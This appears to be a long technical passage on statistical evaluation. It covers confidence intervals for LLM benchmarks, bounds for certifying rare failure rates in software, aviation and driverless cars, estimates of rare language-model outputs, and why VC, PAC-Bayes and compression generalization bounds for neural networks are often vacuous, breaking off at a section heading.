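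When a model's output varies from run to run, an evaluator with a fixed number of runs must decide how many to use on new tasks and how many on repeating old ones. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded results on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark with 880 tasks and five planned runs of each. They used 1,100 outputs, enough for one run of every task and a second run of 220. When the repeats mostly agree, the unseen runs probably do too, so the interval can be narrower. It was narrower on average than with uniform sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, by a median of 30.6%. The guarantee covers only the score on the 4,400 planned runs, not performance on new tasks.

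### Guaranteed or average coverage

Some critics find exact limits, such as Clopper-Pearson, too cautious. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues against normal-approximation intervals for small benchmarks but doesn't recommend Clopper-Pearson as the replacement.

In their main experiment with independent questions, they drew 100 true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 test sets for each, at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They then measured coverage, the share of intervals that contained the true accuracy. At 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals from the normal approximation had 92.5% coverage, and coverage was lower on smaller tests. On a real benchmark of 20 questions, some of these intervals extended above 100% accuracy, and others had no width because a model with a perfect score shows no variance. Langford, who called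 the method "a relic of times when computational effort was expensive," had complained of both faults in 2005 after testing decision trees on a collection of standard datasets.

Bowyer and colleagues prefer two alternatives, the Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior over accuracies. The Wilson interval also uses a normal curve, but computes the variance at each candidate value rather than at the observed rate, so its width doesn't shrink to zero after a perfect score. Both came close to 95% coverage in the simulations, while Clopper-Pearson intervals contained the true accuracy more often than required and were wider as a result.

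But the coverage in that experiment is an average over accuracies spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a good classifier's accuracy is near 1. After zero mistakes on 100 examples, the one-sided 95% Wilson limit on true error is 2.63%, and the exact limit is 2.95%. A classifier with a true error of 2.7% will make no mistakes on 100 examples about 6.5% of the time, and each time the Wilson limit will be too low. That is slightly more often than the 5% a 95% limit allows, and it happens with the kind of classifier people are likely to want certified. The Bayesian limit in this case is 2.92%, so it is barely tighter than the exact limit.

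Thulin calculated that the guarantee makes the two-sided exact interval longer than the Wilson interval by about 1/n on average, whatever the error rate or confidence level. With 100 examples, this adds one percentage point to an interval that would otherwise be about 12 points long at a 10% error rate. With 10,000, it adds a hundredth of a point. An exact interval five points long at an expected error of 5% requires 329 labeled examples, compared with about 292 without the extra 1/n. He notes that some regulators require exact intervals, and that the binomial model behind them is unusual in that it is often literally true rather than an approximation.

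Wilson intervals suit error bars on a chart comparing dozens of models, where correct coverage on average is a sensible aim. A certificate for one classifier needs a limit that holds at that classifier's own error rate, and getting one takes only 37 extra labels.

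## Certifying very low failure rates

When a classifier makes no mistakes on its test, the exact binomial bound becomes simple enough to work out by hand. The probability of n clean trials, (1 − p)^n for a failure rate p, is at most e^(−np), which drops to δ when np reaches ln(1/δ). So after n clean trials, with confidence 1 − δ,

failure rate ≤ ln(1/δ)/n.

At 95% confidence the limit is about 3/n, and at 99% it is about 4.6/n. Certifying a rate of one in a million at 95% therefore takes about 3 million error-free trials. Hoeffding's inequality would require 2.996/(2 × 10^−12), or about 1.5 trillion, half a million times as many.

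To pass such a test reliably, a system needs a true failure rate well below the rate being certified. If its true rate is one in ten million, it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3 million trials. For a 95% chance of no failures, it needs a rate of about one in 58 million.

### One failure, and a billion uses

One failure raises the 95% limit from 3.00/n to 4.74/n, two raise it to 6.30/n, and ten raise it to about 17/n. After one failure in 3 million trials, the tester can claim only that the failure rate is below about 1.6 in a million. Certifying one in a million despite one failure takes 4.74 million trials, and the tester has to choose that number beforehand. Suppose a tester plans 3 million trials, sees one failure, runs another 1.75 million and accepts the system if those are clean. A system with a true failure rate of one in a million would then pass 7.6% of the time instead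 of 5%, because it has two chances to pass.

Even a low limit on the failure rate can allow many failures once a system is widely used. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the limit is 0.03%, which allows about 300,000 failures over a billion uses. After 3 million such tests, the limit still allows 1,000. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point about language models, where large-scale use can make improbable events eventually certain.

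### Average error and the worst case

The 0.03% is an average over the input distribution. The failures could be spread thinly over all users or all fall on one user in 3,300, for whom the classifier is always wrong. The clean test can't distinguish the two cases. The average matters even less if someone can choose the inputs, since an attacker who finds one failing input can send it repeatedly.

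A worst-case guarantee must cover inputs that nobody tested, so it needs an assumption about how behaviour on one input relates to behaviour on another. Engineers can often make such an assumption about a bridge, because one that holds ten tonnes will also hold nine. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that this reasoning doesn't work for software, where failures come from specific, non-obvious combinations of events and there is usually no stress factor to increase.

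An average failure rate also counts minor and serious failures equally. If a failure can cost up to $1 million, 10,000 trials without a failure give an upper bound of $300 on the average cost per use, because every failure the test missed could cost the full $1 million. A tester can count serious failures separately, but after n trials without one, the upper bound on their rate is still 3/n, even if they are much rarer than minor failures.

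### Why testing alone cannot establish ultra-high reliability

Civil aviation requires fewer than 10^−9 catastrophic failure conditions per hour of flight. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this isn't extravagant. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated the test time for a target about ten times as strict, a failure probability of 10^−9 over a whole ten-hour mission. Such a system fails on average once in 10^10 hours, so a tester would expect to wait over a million years for the first failure with one copy running, or about 114 years with 10,000 copies. The zero-failure rule at 95% confidence roughly triples both figures.

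They then examined two ways to avoid so much testing. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed six bugs. A line fitted to the logarithms of these rates predicts that the program would meet the target after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in tests of a command and control system, where increasing the running time nearly twelvefold improved the estimated time between failures less than fourfold. They also warn that each repair may introduce a new fault, which only a long run without failures can rule out.

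The other way is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let them vote. If each version fails once in a million executions, independently of the others, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion executions, or about 10^−8 per hour at one execution per second. Without independence, the hourly figure could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence predicts. Such an experiment wouldn't be useful for very reliable programs. If the versions fail together once in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing will most likely show no joint failure, and the testers may wrongly conclude that the versions are independent.

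Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that act rarely in use but can be tested quickly, which can include classifiers. For a system that receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to test, they calculate that the expected wait for a failure at the 10^−9 target is only 1.32 years. A classifier that reads a few scans a day could process millions of stored scans in a short time. But somebody has to know the right answer for each scan, and they note that checking answers often takes longer than producing them.

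Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry that do not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 trials without a failure can support a claim of that rate. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level, but also states that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

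### Driverless miles

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the zero-failure rule to driverless cars. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet does no worse, its cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, enough to observe about 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish the fatality rate before the cars went on sale.

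Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has since come close to 275 million miles through commercial service. Its safety page lists 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. At the 2013 national rate, about three deaths would be expected over that distance. Even with no deaths, Waymo would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's threshold. The company says it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes, and it doesn't report them separately.

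The evidence on more common harms is much stronger. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than its benchmark for human drivers on comparable streets, a 95% reduction. These figures imply about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. With three crashes observed, the exact 95% upper limit on the expected number is 7.75, so if the benchmark is right, the true reduction is at least about 87%. The company includes deaths in this category because a system that caused only fatal crashes would otherwise look safe. The limit therefore also applies to fatal crashes, but it equals 2.9 per 100 million miles, well above the national rate of 1.09 deaths.

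Some independent evidence also comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (July 2026) reported 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than for human drivers, over about 50 million driverless miles. The reduction for all crashes was 68%, though in Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers. Waymo's counts include crashes regardless of fault. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, which reviewed 78 of the more serious crashes, describes an SUV that tried to drive around a Waymo car and hit a pickup truck in the next lane.

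The total also pools many software releases, but a test-set bound applies to one fixed system. Waymo defends the pooling as normal in vehicle safety research and notes that splitting the miles would reduce statistical power. If the current release had driven 20 million of those miles without a serious crash, its limit would be 15 per 100 million miles, not far below the human benchmark of 21. None of the cities gets much snow, so the miles can't support a claim about driving in snow.

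### Adding evidence from outside the test

A Bayesian argument starts from a prior distribution over failure rates and updates it with the test results. Littlewood and Strigini describe the prior with two numbers, a and b. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of lasting another t hours is

((b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t))^a.

For an observer with no prior knowledge, the probability of surviving another t hours after t₀ failure-free hours reduces to t₀/(t₀ + t). A thousand failure-free hours then give even odds of surviving another thousand, which is far too weak to support a failure rate of 10^−9 per hour. Strong prior beliefs give a much better answer. With a = 1, the median time to the next failure is b + t₀, so someone who tests for 1,000 hours and claims a median of a million must have started with b = 999,000, and almost all the confidence comes from the prior.

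The prior could come from the record of the team or method that built the system. If a method has succeeded in all n of its past projects, and the observer began with no opinion, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 20 successes, the next product still has a 4.5% chance of missing its target. The calculation assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure that for software. They expect a good record combined with a clean test to help somewhat, but not dramatically.

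Littlewood and Rushby rely instead on how the system is built. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains that the architecture fixes the form of the failure probability, so engineers can calculate it with simple arithmetic. In their best-known case, a complex main system has a backup simple enough that it may contain no faults. Suppose the main system fails on one demand in 10,000, and there is a 1% chance that the backup contains any fault. Whether the backup contains a fault doesn't depend on which demand arrives, so the chance that both systems fail on a given demand is at most one in a million. This avoids the problem of programs failing on the same inputs, but someone still has to justify the 1% figure.

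Simulation is another source of evidence. Waymo reconstructed fatal human crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. Treating this as evidence about road deaths requires assuming that the simulator is accurate and that the software's own fatal mistakes would resemble people's.

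### Searching for rare failures, or extrapolating to them

Importance sampling draws inputs from an altered distribution in which failures are more common. To correct for the change, it weights each failing input by its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the altered one. If failures occur once in a million inputs, and the altered distribution makes each of them 100,000 times as likely, a thousand samples will contain about a hundred failures, enough to estimate the rate to within about 10%.

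Sampling from an altered distribution gives a tighter limit only if the tester can show that failures are confined to inputs with small weights. Suppose the tester draws n inputs from the altered distribution and none fails. The failure rate there is at most 3/n at 95% confidence, so the original rate is at most 3w/n, where w is the largest weight of any input that could fail. The weights average 1 over the altered distribution, so some are at least 1. If the tester cannot rule out failures on those inputs, w is at least 1 and the limit is no better than the ordinary 3/n.

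Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared importance sampling with extrapolation on small language models. Both methods estimated how often a model would rank a particular token (a word or piece of a word) as the most likely next one, on prompts drawn from artificial distributions. The tokens they used ranked first between about once in 100,000 prompts and once in a billion, and they found the true rates by running the models on about four billion samples. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times. If a token never ranked first in that many random prompts, that result alone would give an upper limit of about one in 22,000 on its rate.

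The two importance-sampling methods searched for prompts that produce the token. The extrapolation methods fitted a simple probability distribution to the model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then calculated how often that distribution would produce the token. On two of the models, the importance-sampling estimates were typically off by a factor of four to six, based on their average squared error on a logarithmic scale. The better extrapolation method was off by a factor of seven to nine, and guessing the same rate for every token was off by a factor of about thirteen. These estimates of very small probabilities are useful, but none comes with an upper limit that holds 95% of the time.

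*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* found weaknesses in both approaches. For the rarest targets, importance sampling often finds no triggering input and estimates their probability as zero, which is a dangerous error in a safety test. It also requires the exact probability of every input, which is hard to get for real user prompts. Extrapolation tends to overestimate the probability of rare events, because the model's internal activity has extreme values that the fitted distribution handles badly. The paper proposes a new scoring rule for such estimates and a method that approaches the rare event in stages. A one-in-a-million event might be split into six stages, each with a probability of one in ten, so that no single stage requires millions of samples. This works only if the score that defines the stages tracks how close an input is to causing the failure.

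*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) extrapolates from sampled outputs and covers behaviours broader than producing a single token, such as helping with dangerous chemistry. For each test query, the method estimates the probability that the model produces the harmful behaviour, even if it hasn't done so in any ordinary test. The largest of these probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases, and the paper extends that trend to forecast the largest probabilities in sets of up to a thousand times as many queries. This uses more information from each query than a count of failures does, but it assumes that the trend continues beyond the data. If one query in ten million contains a phrase that triggers the behaviour every time, and the other queries give no hint of it, both a test of 10,000 queries and the forecast based on it will almost certainly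 miss the behaviour.

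## Why bounds computed from training error become vacuous

Suppose 1,048,576 classifiers all guess at random between two labels, and someone tries every one of them on the same 20 examples. Each has a 1 in 2^20 (1,048,576) chance of getting all the labels right, so there is a 63% chance that at least one does. A classifier that does has zero training error, and Hoeffding's one-sided formula gives an upper limit of 27% on its true error at 95% confidence, but its true error is 50%.

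Hoeffding's inequality covers only a classifier chosen before seeing the sample. Here the classifier was chosen after the results were known, and it was the luckiest candidate. Training a neural network also searches for settings that do well on the sample, but over vastly more candidates.

### The union bound over a finite class

The repair is to limit the chance that the sample flatters *any* of the candidates. Let H be a set of |H| classifiers, fixed before anyone draws the data. For each one, the chance that its true error exceeds its training error by ε or more is at most e^(−2nε²). By the union bound, the chance that this happens to at least one of them is at most |H| × e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ gives

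true error ≤ training error + √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the inequality holds for every classifier in H at once, so it holds for the one the learner picks, however it does so. Theorists call this kind of guarantee uniform convergence. For the lucky guesser, the limit rises from 27% to 65%, which is correct but vacuous.

The margin depends on the number of candidate classifiers only through its logarithm, so choosing among a modest number of them widens it only slightly. Picking the best of a thousand classifiers on 10,000 examples widens the margin from 1.2 percentage points to 2.2. But a network with a million parameters, each stored as a 32-bit number, has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, and the natural logarithm of that is about 22.2 million. With 50,000 training examples, the margin is √(22,180,713/100,000), or about 14.9. This is 1,490 percentage points,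 which makes the bound vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 100%.

Storing the parameters in 8 bits only halves the margin. Reducing the margin to 10 percentage points would take about 1.1 billion examples or, with the original 50,000, a network of about 45 parameters. The exact binomial calculation removes most of the slack in a test-set bound, but it doesn't help here. For a network that makes no training mistakes, it gives an upper limit on the error rate that is within 10^−192 of 100%.

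### Unequal weights

The union bound also works if the classifiers get unequal shares of δ. Langford's Occam's razor bound uses a weight P(c), fixed in advance, to set the share for each classifier c, so ln(1/P(c)) replaces ln|H| in the formula above.

Any description language fixed in advance supplies such weights. A classifier that takes b bits to describe gets weight 2^−b, provided each description marks its own end. With 50,000 examples, a classifier described in 1,000 bits has a margin of 8.3 points. A million 32-bit parameters written out in full take 32 million bits, which makes the bound vacuous. Some non-vacuous bounds for large networks come from finding much shorter descriptions.

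Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give an example that shows why the language has to be fixed before the observations are seen. An unknown function maps the numbers 0 to 18 to themselves, with arithmetic modulo 19, and three observations are f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. The function f(x) = x fits them and belongs to the family of 361 straight lines. The cubic x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) also fits them and belongs to the family of 361 cubics with the same two leading terms. The union bound would give both families the same penalty because they are the same size, but the line predicts f(0) = 0 and the cubic predicts f(0) = 9. The bound doesn't cover the family of cubics, because its leading terms came from the three observations.

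Langford also proves that nobody can improve the Occam bound in general without extra information. He constructs a problem in which each classifier reads a different feature of the input and the classifiers make errors independently. The bound then fails with probability at least δ − δ², which is 4.75% when δ, the allowed failure rate, is 5%. He also points out that all the classifiers might be identical, in which case a test-set bound would be valid for the training data, with no correction for choosing among them. Neighbouring settings of a neural network are closer to identical classifiers than to independent ones, since they make many of the same mistakes.

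### Infinite classes

If the parameters are real numbers, H is infinite and so is ln|H|. Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved this problem by counting the different ways the class can label a given set of points. A class shatters a set of points if it can produce every possible labelling of them, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. Straight lines in the plane can shatter any three points that aren't in a row, but no set of four, so their VC dimension is 3.

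The proof first replaces the true error, which depends on all possible inputs, with the error on an imaginary second sample of n examples. This step, called symmetrization, leaves only 2n points to consider. Bottou recounts in *Making Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds accurate* that a class of VC dimension h can label these points in at most (2en/h)^h ways when h is small compared with n. For straight lines and 1,000 points, that is at most 744 million labellings, out of about 10^301 conceivable ones. The proof then applies the union bound to the labellings.

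For two labels, uniform convergence holds on every distribution if and only if the VC dimension is finite. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) calls this result fundamental to the theory. But a finite VC dimension doesn't guarantee a useful bound. The VC dimension of a neural network grows with its number of weights, and once it reaches 2n, where n is the number of training examples, the class may be able to produce all 2^(2n) labellings of 2n points. The error bound is then above 100%, no matter how large n is.

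Rademacher complexity measures the capacity of a class of classifiers on the actual training inputs. Each input gets a random label, +1 or −1, and the complexity is the correlation with these labels achieved by the best-matching classifier in the class, averaged over all random assignments. It is 0 for a class with a single classifier, because that classifier's correlation with random labels averages out, and 1 for a class that can fit any labels. The margin added to the training error is at least as large as the complexity, so for the second class it is at least 100 percentage points.

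### Where the tightness goes

Bottou lists five places where the VC argument can lose tightness:

1. The bound covers the worst possible data distribution, and real data may be much kinder.
2. It covers every function in the class, including many that no sensible training method would return.
3. Symmetrization is itself an inequality with some slack.
4. The formula (2en/h)^h can be far above the true number of labellings.
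5. The union bound adds up the failure probabilities as if no two failures ever happened together.

He then measured how much remained after removing the first four. He took 1,000 images of handwritten digits, split them randomly in half, and trained a network with 60,000 parameters on one half. Over 1,000 such splits, the median training error was 7.5% and the median error on the other half was 14%. The ordinary VC bound on the error on the other half was 125%.

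Comparing the two halves directly makes symmetrization unnecessary. To avoid the other three losses, Bottou counted only the error patterns that training produced on these images, where a pattern is the list of digits the network got wrong. The bound would match the observed errors if there were 62 patterns. His 18,000 splits produced 18,000 different patterns, so he inferred that there were probably more than 100 million. Even with 100 million patterns, the bound on the gap would be within a factor of two of the observed gap, because only the logarithm of the number matters.

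Most of the remaining looseness comes from the union bound. Two error patterns typically differed on about 75 of the 1,000 digits, whereas independently scattered mistakes would have made them differ on about 180. The network got most digits either always right or always wrong, whichever split it was trained on. An unlucky split therefore makes many patterns look too good at once, and the union bound, which adds up their probabilities, counts that same split many times. When Bottou grouped similar patterns, he got bounds within a factor of two of the observed test error. He concedes that this takes far more computing than measuring the test error, but defends it as a way of understanding the mathematics.

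### Random labels

An experiment showed that better counting alone could never be enough. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard image networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, after replacing every label with a random one. They kept the architecture, optimizer and optimizer settings unchanged. The network that Hardt and Recht use as an example, with about 1.6 million parameters, fitted all 50,000 random labels, but its test accuracy was 9.8%, about the same as guessing. On ImageNet, a network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories. Networks also fitted the labels perfectly when random noise replaced the photographs.

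The network's capacity alone therefore can't explain its success. A distribution-free bound also has to cover the random-label problem, where the training error was zero and the true error was 90%, so any valid margin had to be at least 90 points. A margin computed only from the class of networks, n and δ is the same for the real labels, where the gap was 11 to 14 points. Rademacher complexity also depends on the inputs, but not on their true labels, so it doesn't separate the two cases either. Uniform stability measures how much a training method's output can change when one example changes. Zhang and colleagues object that it ignores the labels too.

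Penalties that discourage complicated networks don't explain the difference. Training on the real labels without them lowered test accuracy by only a few points, and with a standard penalty on large weights, every network except AlexNet, an older architecture, still fitted random labels. Fitting random labels also doesn't require an unusually large network. Zhang and colleagues constructed a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters that can fit any labels on n inputs of d numbers each. For CIFAR-10, that is about 103,000 parameters.

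Many researchers concluded that training itself must favour simple solutions among the many that fit the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that these researchers call a network simple, for example because its weights are small, without a theorem connecting that property to a small gap between training error and true error. The Occam bound is such a theorem for networks with short descriptions, but the description language must be chosen before seeing the data, and it is hard to describe a large network in a few thousand bits.

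### Counting only what training produces

After 2016, theorists derived many bounds that depend on the trained network, using quantities such as the size of its weights or their distance from their starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested some of these bounds on five-layer networks trained on handwritten digits. As the number of training examples, n, grew, the test error fell roughly in proportion to n^−0.43, but the bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. Ten times as much data therefore cut the error by a factor of about 2.7 and raised the bounds by a factor of at least 4.8. The bounds grew because the weights moved further from their starting values when there was more data to fit. These results came from training that updated the weights after each example, and the bounds scaled better with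 n when the batches were larger.

Nagarajan and Kolter then proved that uniform convergence can fail even in its most favourable form, when the class contains only the classifiers that training returns. Their main example is a linear classifier. Each input has a few informative coordinates, which determine the label, and D coordinates of random noise, where D is much larger than n. One step of gradient descent from zero sets the weights to the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1.

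The classifier's score for an example is positive if it gets the label right. For a new example, the informative coordinates contribute 4 to the score, and the noise contributes a random amount with a standard deviation of 32√(n/D), which is about 1 if D is 1,000 times n. The classifier then errs on about one new example in 25,000. For a training example, the weights contain a copy of that example's noise, which adds about 32 and raises the score to 36. Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example changes the score to 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets all the altered examples wrong.

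The noise is symmetric, so the reversed sample is as likely as the original. A uniform convergence bound may exclude a fraction δ of all possible samples as unlucky, but it must hold for every classifier trained on a remaining sample and evaluated on any remaining sample. If δ is at most 1/4, at least one sample and its reversed version both remain. The classifier trained on the first has almost no true error but 100% error on the second, so the bound is nearly 100 percentage points even though the actual generalization gap is close to zero.

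Nagarajan and Kolter found something similar in an ordinary network with 100,000 hidden units. They trained it to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.1, in 1,000 dimensions, and its test error fell as the training set grew. But when they moved each training point straight across to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified every moved point, even when there were about 60,000 of them.

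Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their proof does not rule out a bound that controls only how far true error can exceed sample error. In the reversed sample, the classifier's error is far above its true error, which is the opposite case. They knew of no existing technique that gives such a one-sided bound, and they show that PAC-Bayes bounds, which are usually stated in one direction, are also nearly vacuous in these examples. Deleting the noise weights would give a classifier with few parameters and a good bound, but that bound would apply only to the simplified classifier, not to the original.

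Researchers have continued to work on narrower classes. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2026) covers bounds restricted to the settings the optimizer visits on its way to a solution, which are a small part of all possible settings. Ebtekar and colleagues cite evidence on both sides and consider it still unclear whether uniform convergence can explain how practical networks behave.

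### What the training sample leaves undetermined

Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem concerns one method of proof. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, consider every possible way to estimate true error from the training sample and the resulting classifier. If the class has a large VC dimension d and there are at most d/2 examples, then for any such estimator there is some combination of learning algorithm and distribution for which the estimate is off by about 1/8 or more, roughly half the time. This holds even when some classifier in the class is perfect.

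Suppose we label each of 100,000 images by a coin flip and draw 50,000 training examples from them with replacement, which leaves about 61% of the images unseen. One learning algorithm is biased toward a particular labelling, which happens to be the right one, so its true error is zero. Another picks at random among all the labellings that fit the sample, so it gets half of the unseen images wrong and has a true error of about 30%. In both cases, the estimator receives a random sample and a random labelling that fits it, with the same probabilities. Its best policy is to answer 15% every time, which is always wrong by 15 points. The theorem's general figure is (d − n)/(4d), which is 1/8 when n is half of d and approaches 1/4 when d is much larger than n.

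To be valid for the second algorithm, an upper bound of this kind must be about 30% or more, so it is just as high for the first algorithm, which makes no mistakes. When d is many times n, the second algorithm's true error approaches 50%, and any valid bound of this kind becomes vacuous for both.

Researchers disagree about how many published bounds the theorem covers. Gastpar and colleagues include VC and Rademacher bounds, bounds based on weight sizes or on the training points' distance from the decision boundary, and PAC-Bayes bounds with a fixed prior, because none of these formulas refers to the learning algorithm or the distribution. They acknowledge that some of these bounds may not meet their definition of independence from the algorithm, and that their definition of having too few examples may not fit the cases people care about. They also acknowledge that it may not matter whether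 a bound is tight everywhere, since anyone can compute it for a trained network and see whether it is small.

That last objection is convincing when a bound is used as a certificate, because the theorem allows a valid bound to be small for a particular network on a particular dataset, and some are. It is less convincing when the bound is meant to explain why networks generalize, because a formula that gives small bounds only on some problems doesn't show what those problems have in common. Gastpar and colleagues therefore ask that anyone proposing a bound for large networks state which distributions or algorithms it is meant for.

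Knowing the algorithm helps in estimating its true error, but only up to a point. An algorithm that ignores the data and always returns the same classifier learns nothing, but its training error is an excellent estimate of its true error, by Hoeffding's inequality. Gastpar and colleagues prove that, for suitable classes and too few examples to learn the whole class, if an algorithm learns one part of the class well, then no estimate of its true error is reliable across the whole class.

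The main example uses parity functions, which check whether the number of ones in a fixed subset of the input bits is odd. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a learner that returns one has a true error of either zero or 50%. Suppose the learner returns a member of a certain family of parity functions whenever one fits the sample. If the true function is in the family, the learner may well find it. If not, some member will often fit the sample by accident, and the data look much the same. For such a deterministic learner and at least six examples, every estimator of the true error is off by 25 percentage points or more at least 32% of the time in some cases. In a version with 11 labels, every estimator is off by about 45 points in more than 40% of trials, which is hardly better than flipping a coin. Neural networks can represent parity functions,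 and some specially designed ones can learn them, but the result doesn't show that networks trained on photographs behave this way.

*Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) narrows down when estimation is possible. It proves another negative result for very small samples, of at most √d/10 examples. For any algorithm that favours a certain subset of the class, every estimator is off by at least 25 percentage points at least one time in six. The paper also proves that sufficiently stable algorithms have tight bounds, where stable means that removing several examples hardly changes the loss. The estimator used for this result trains on part of the sample and tests on the rest, so it is a test-set bound carried over to the classifier trained on the whole sample. The case between √d and d examples is still open.

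*A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (Feldman, Kale and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler example of impossibility, which amounts to adding one perfect classifier to the million guessers. With 20 examples, there is about a 37% chance that exactly one guesser also classifies them all correctly. The two then have identical records, so it is impossible to calculate whether the one selected has a true error of zero or 50%.

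Feldman and colleagues also give a case in which the error rate can be estimated even though the training error is always zero. A simple base classifier makes some mistakes on the training data, and the system memorizes the right answers to those examples. It errs on a new input only if the base classifier is wrong about it and the input isn't in memory. They estimate how often this happens from the share of training examples that the base classifier gets wrong and that occur only once in the sample. If the base classifier is wrong on 300 of 10,000 examples, and 200 of those occur once, the estimate is 2%. They adapted Good and Turing's method for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. Their estimate is accurate for every distribution if the base classifier comes from a class whose VC dimension is small compared with the number of examples.

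## Training-data bounds that give usable numbers

A union bound over every possible setting of a large network's weights is vacuous. PAC-Bayes, model compression and sample compression add a smaller penalty for the choice of classifier, and each has produced informative bounds for neural networks. These bounds often apply to a noisy or compressed version of the network, though, rather than the one people use.

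### Three cheaper charges

In PAC-Bayes, the learner returns a probability distribution Q over classifiers instead of a single one. For each new input, the system draws a classifier from Q and uses its answer. With a neural network, this usually means adding fresh random noise to the weights before every prediction. The learner fixes a prior distribution P before seeing the data, and the charge depends on how far Q has moved from P. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q at once,

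true error of Q ≤ training error of Q + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/(2n)).

Both errors are averages over Q. The divergence KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q(c)/P(c)) over classifiers c drawn from Q. If P is spread evenly over a million classifiers and Q puts all its weight on one of them, the divergence is ln 1,000,000, or 13.8, as in the union bound. If Q is spread evenly over a thousand of them that all do well, the divergence is ln 1,000, or 6.9.

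A weight that tolerates a lot of noise therefore adds little to the divergence. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (Vashishtha, 2026) works through the opposite case, using a network with 4.2 million weights trained on the 60,000 handwritten digits in MNIST. The prior gives each weight a standard deviation of 1, but the network tolerates noise of only 0.048 before its accuracy drops by three points. Each weight then adds about 2.5 to the divergence, and the margin is about 940 percentage points. Successful PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this by tuning the noise separately for each weight.

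Model compression charges by the bit. If a code fixed in advance describes the trained network in b bits,

true error ≤ training error + √((b ln 2 + 2 ln b + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

This is the Occam bound with a weight of 2^−b, plus a small term for stating the length of the description. To keep b small, engineers let training adjust only a few numbers and then round them coarsely, and the guarantee applies to the rounded network. For a 320-bit network with 0.9% training error on 35,000 examples, the bound adds 5.8 points at 99% confidence, which limits the true error to 6.7%. All three methods also have relative-entropy versions, which here lower that limit to 2.5%.

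Sample compression applies when k of the n training examples are enough to reproduce the classifier. A support vector machine, for example, depends only on the examples nearest its decision boundary. The other n − k examples then act as a test set, with a charge for having chosen which k to keep:

true error ≤ error on the other examples + √((ln (n choose k) + 2 ln(k + 1) + ln(3.3√(n − k)/δ))/(2(n − k))).

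With 10,000 examples at 95% confidence, the margin is 6.7 points if the classifier can be reproduced from k = 10 of them and 17 points if it takes k = 100. If the learner had picked the ten examples without looking at the data, the rest would be an ordinary test set and Hoeffding's margin would be 1.2 points. Sample compression certifies the network that training returns, but it requires a special training procedure, because ordinary training doesn't produce a network that can be reproduced from a few examples.

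### The figures up to 2024

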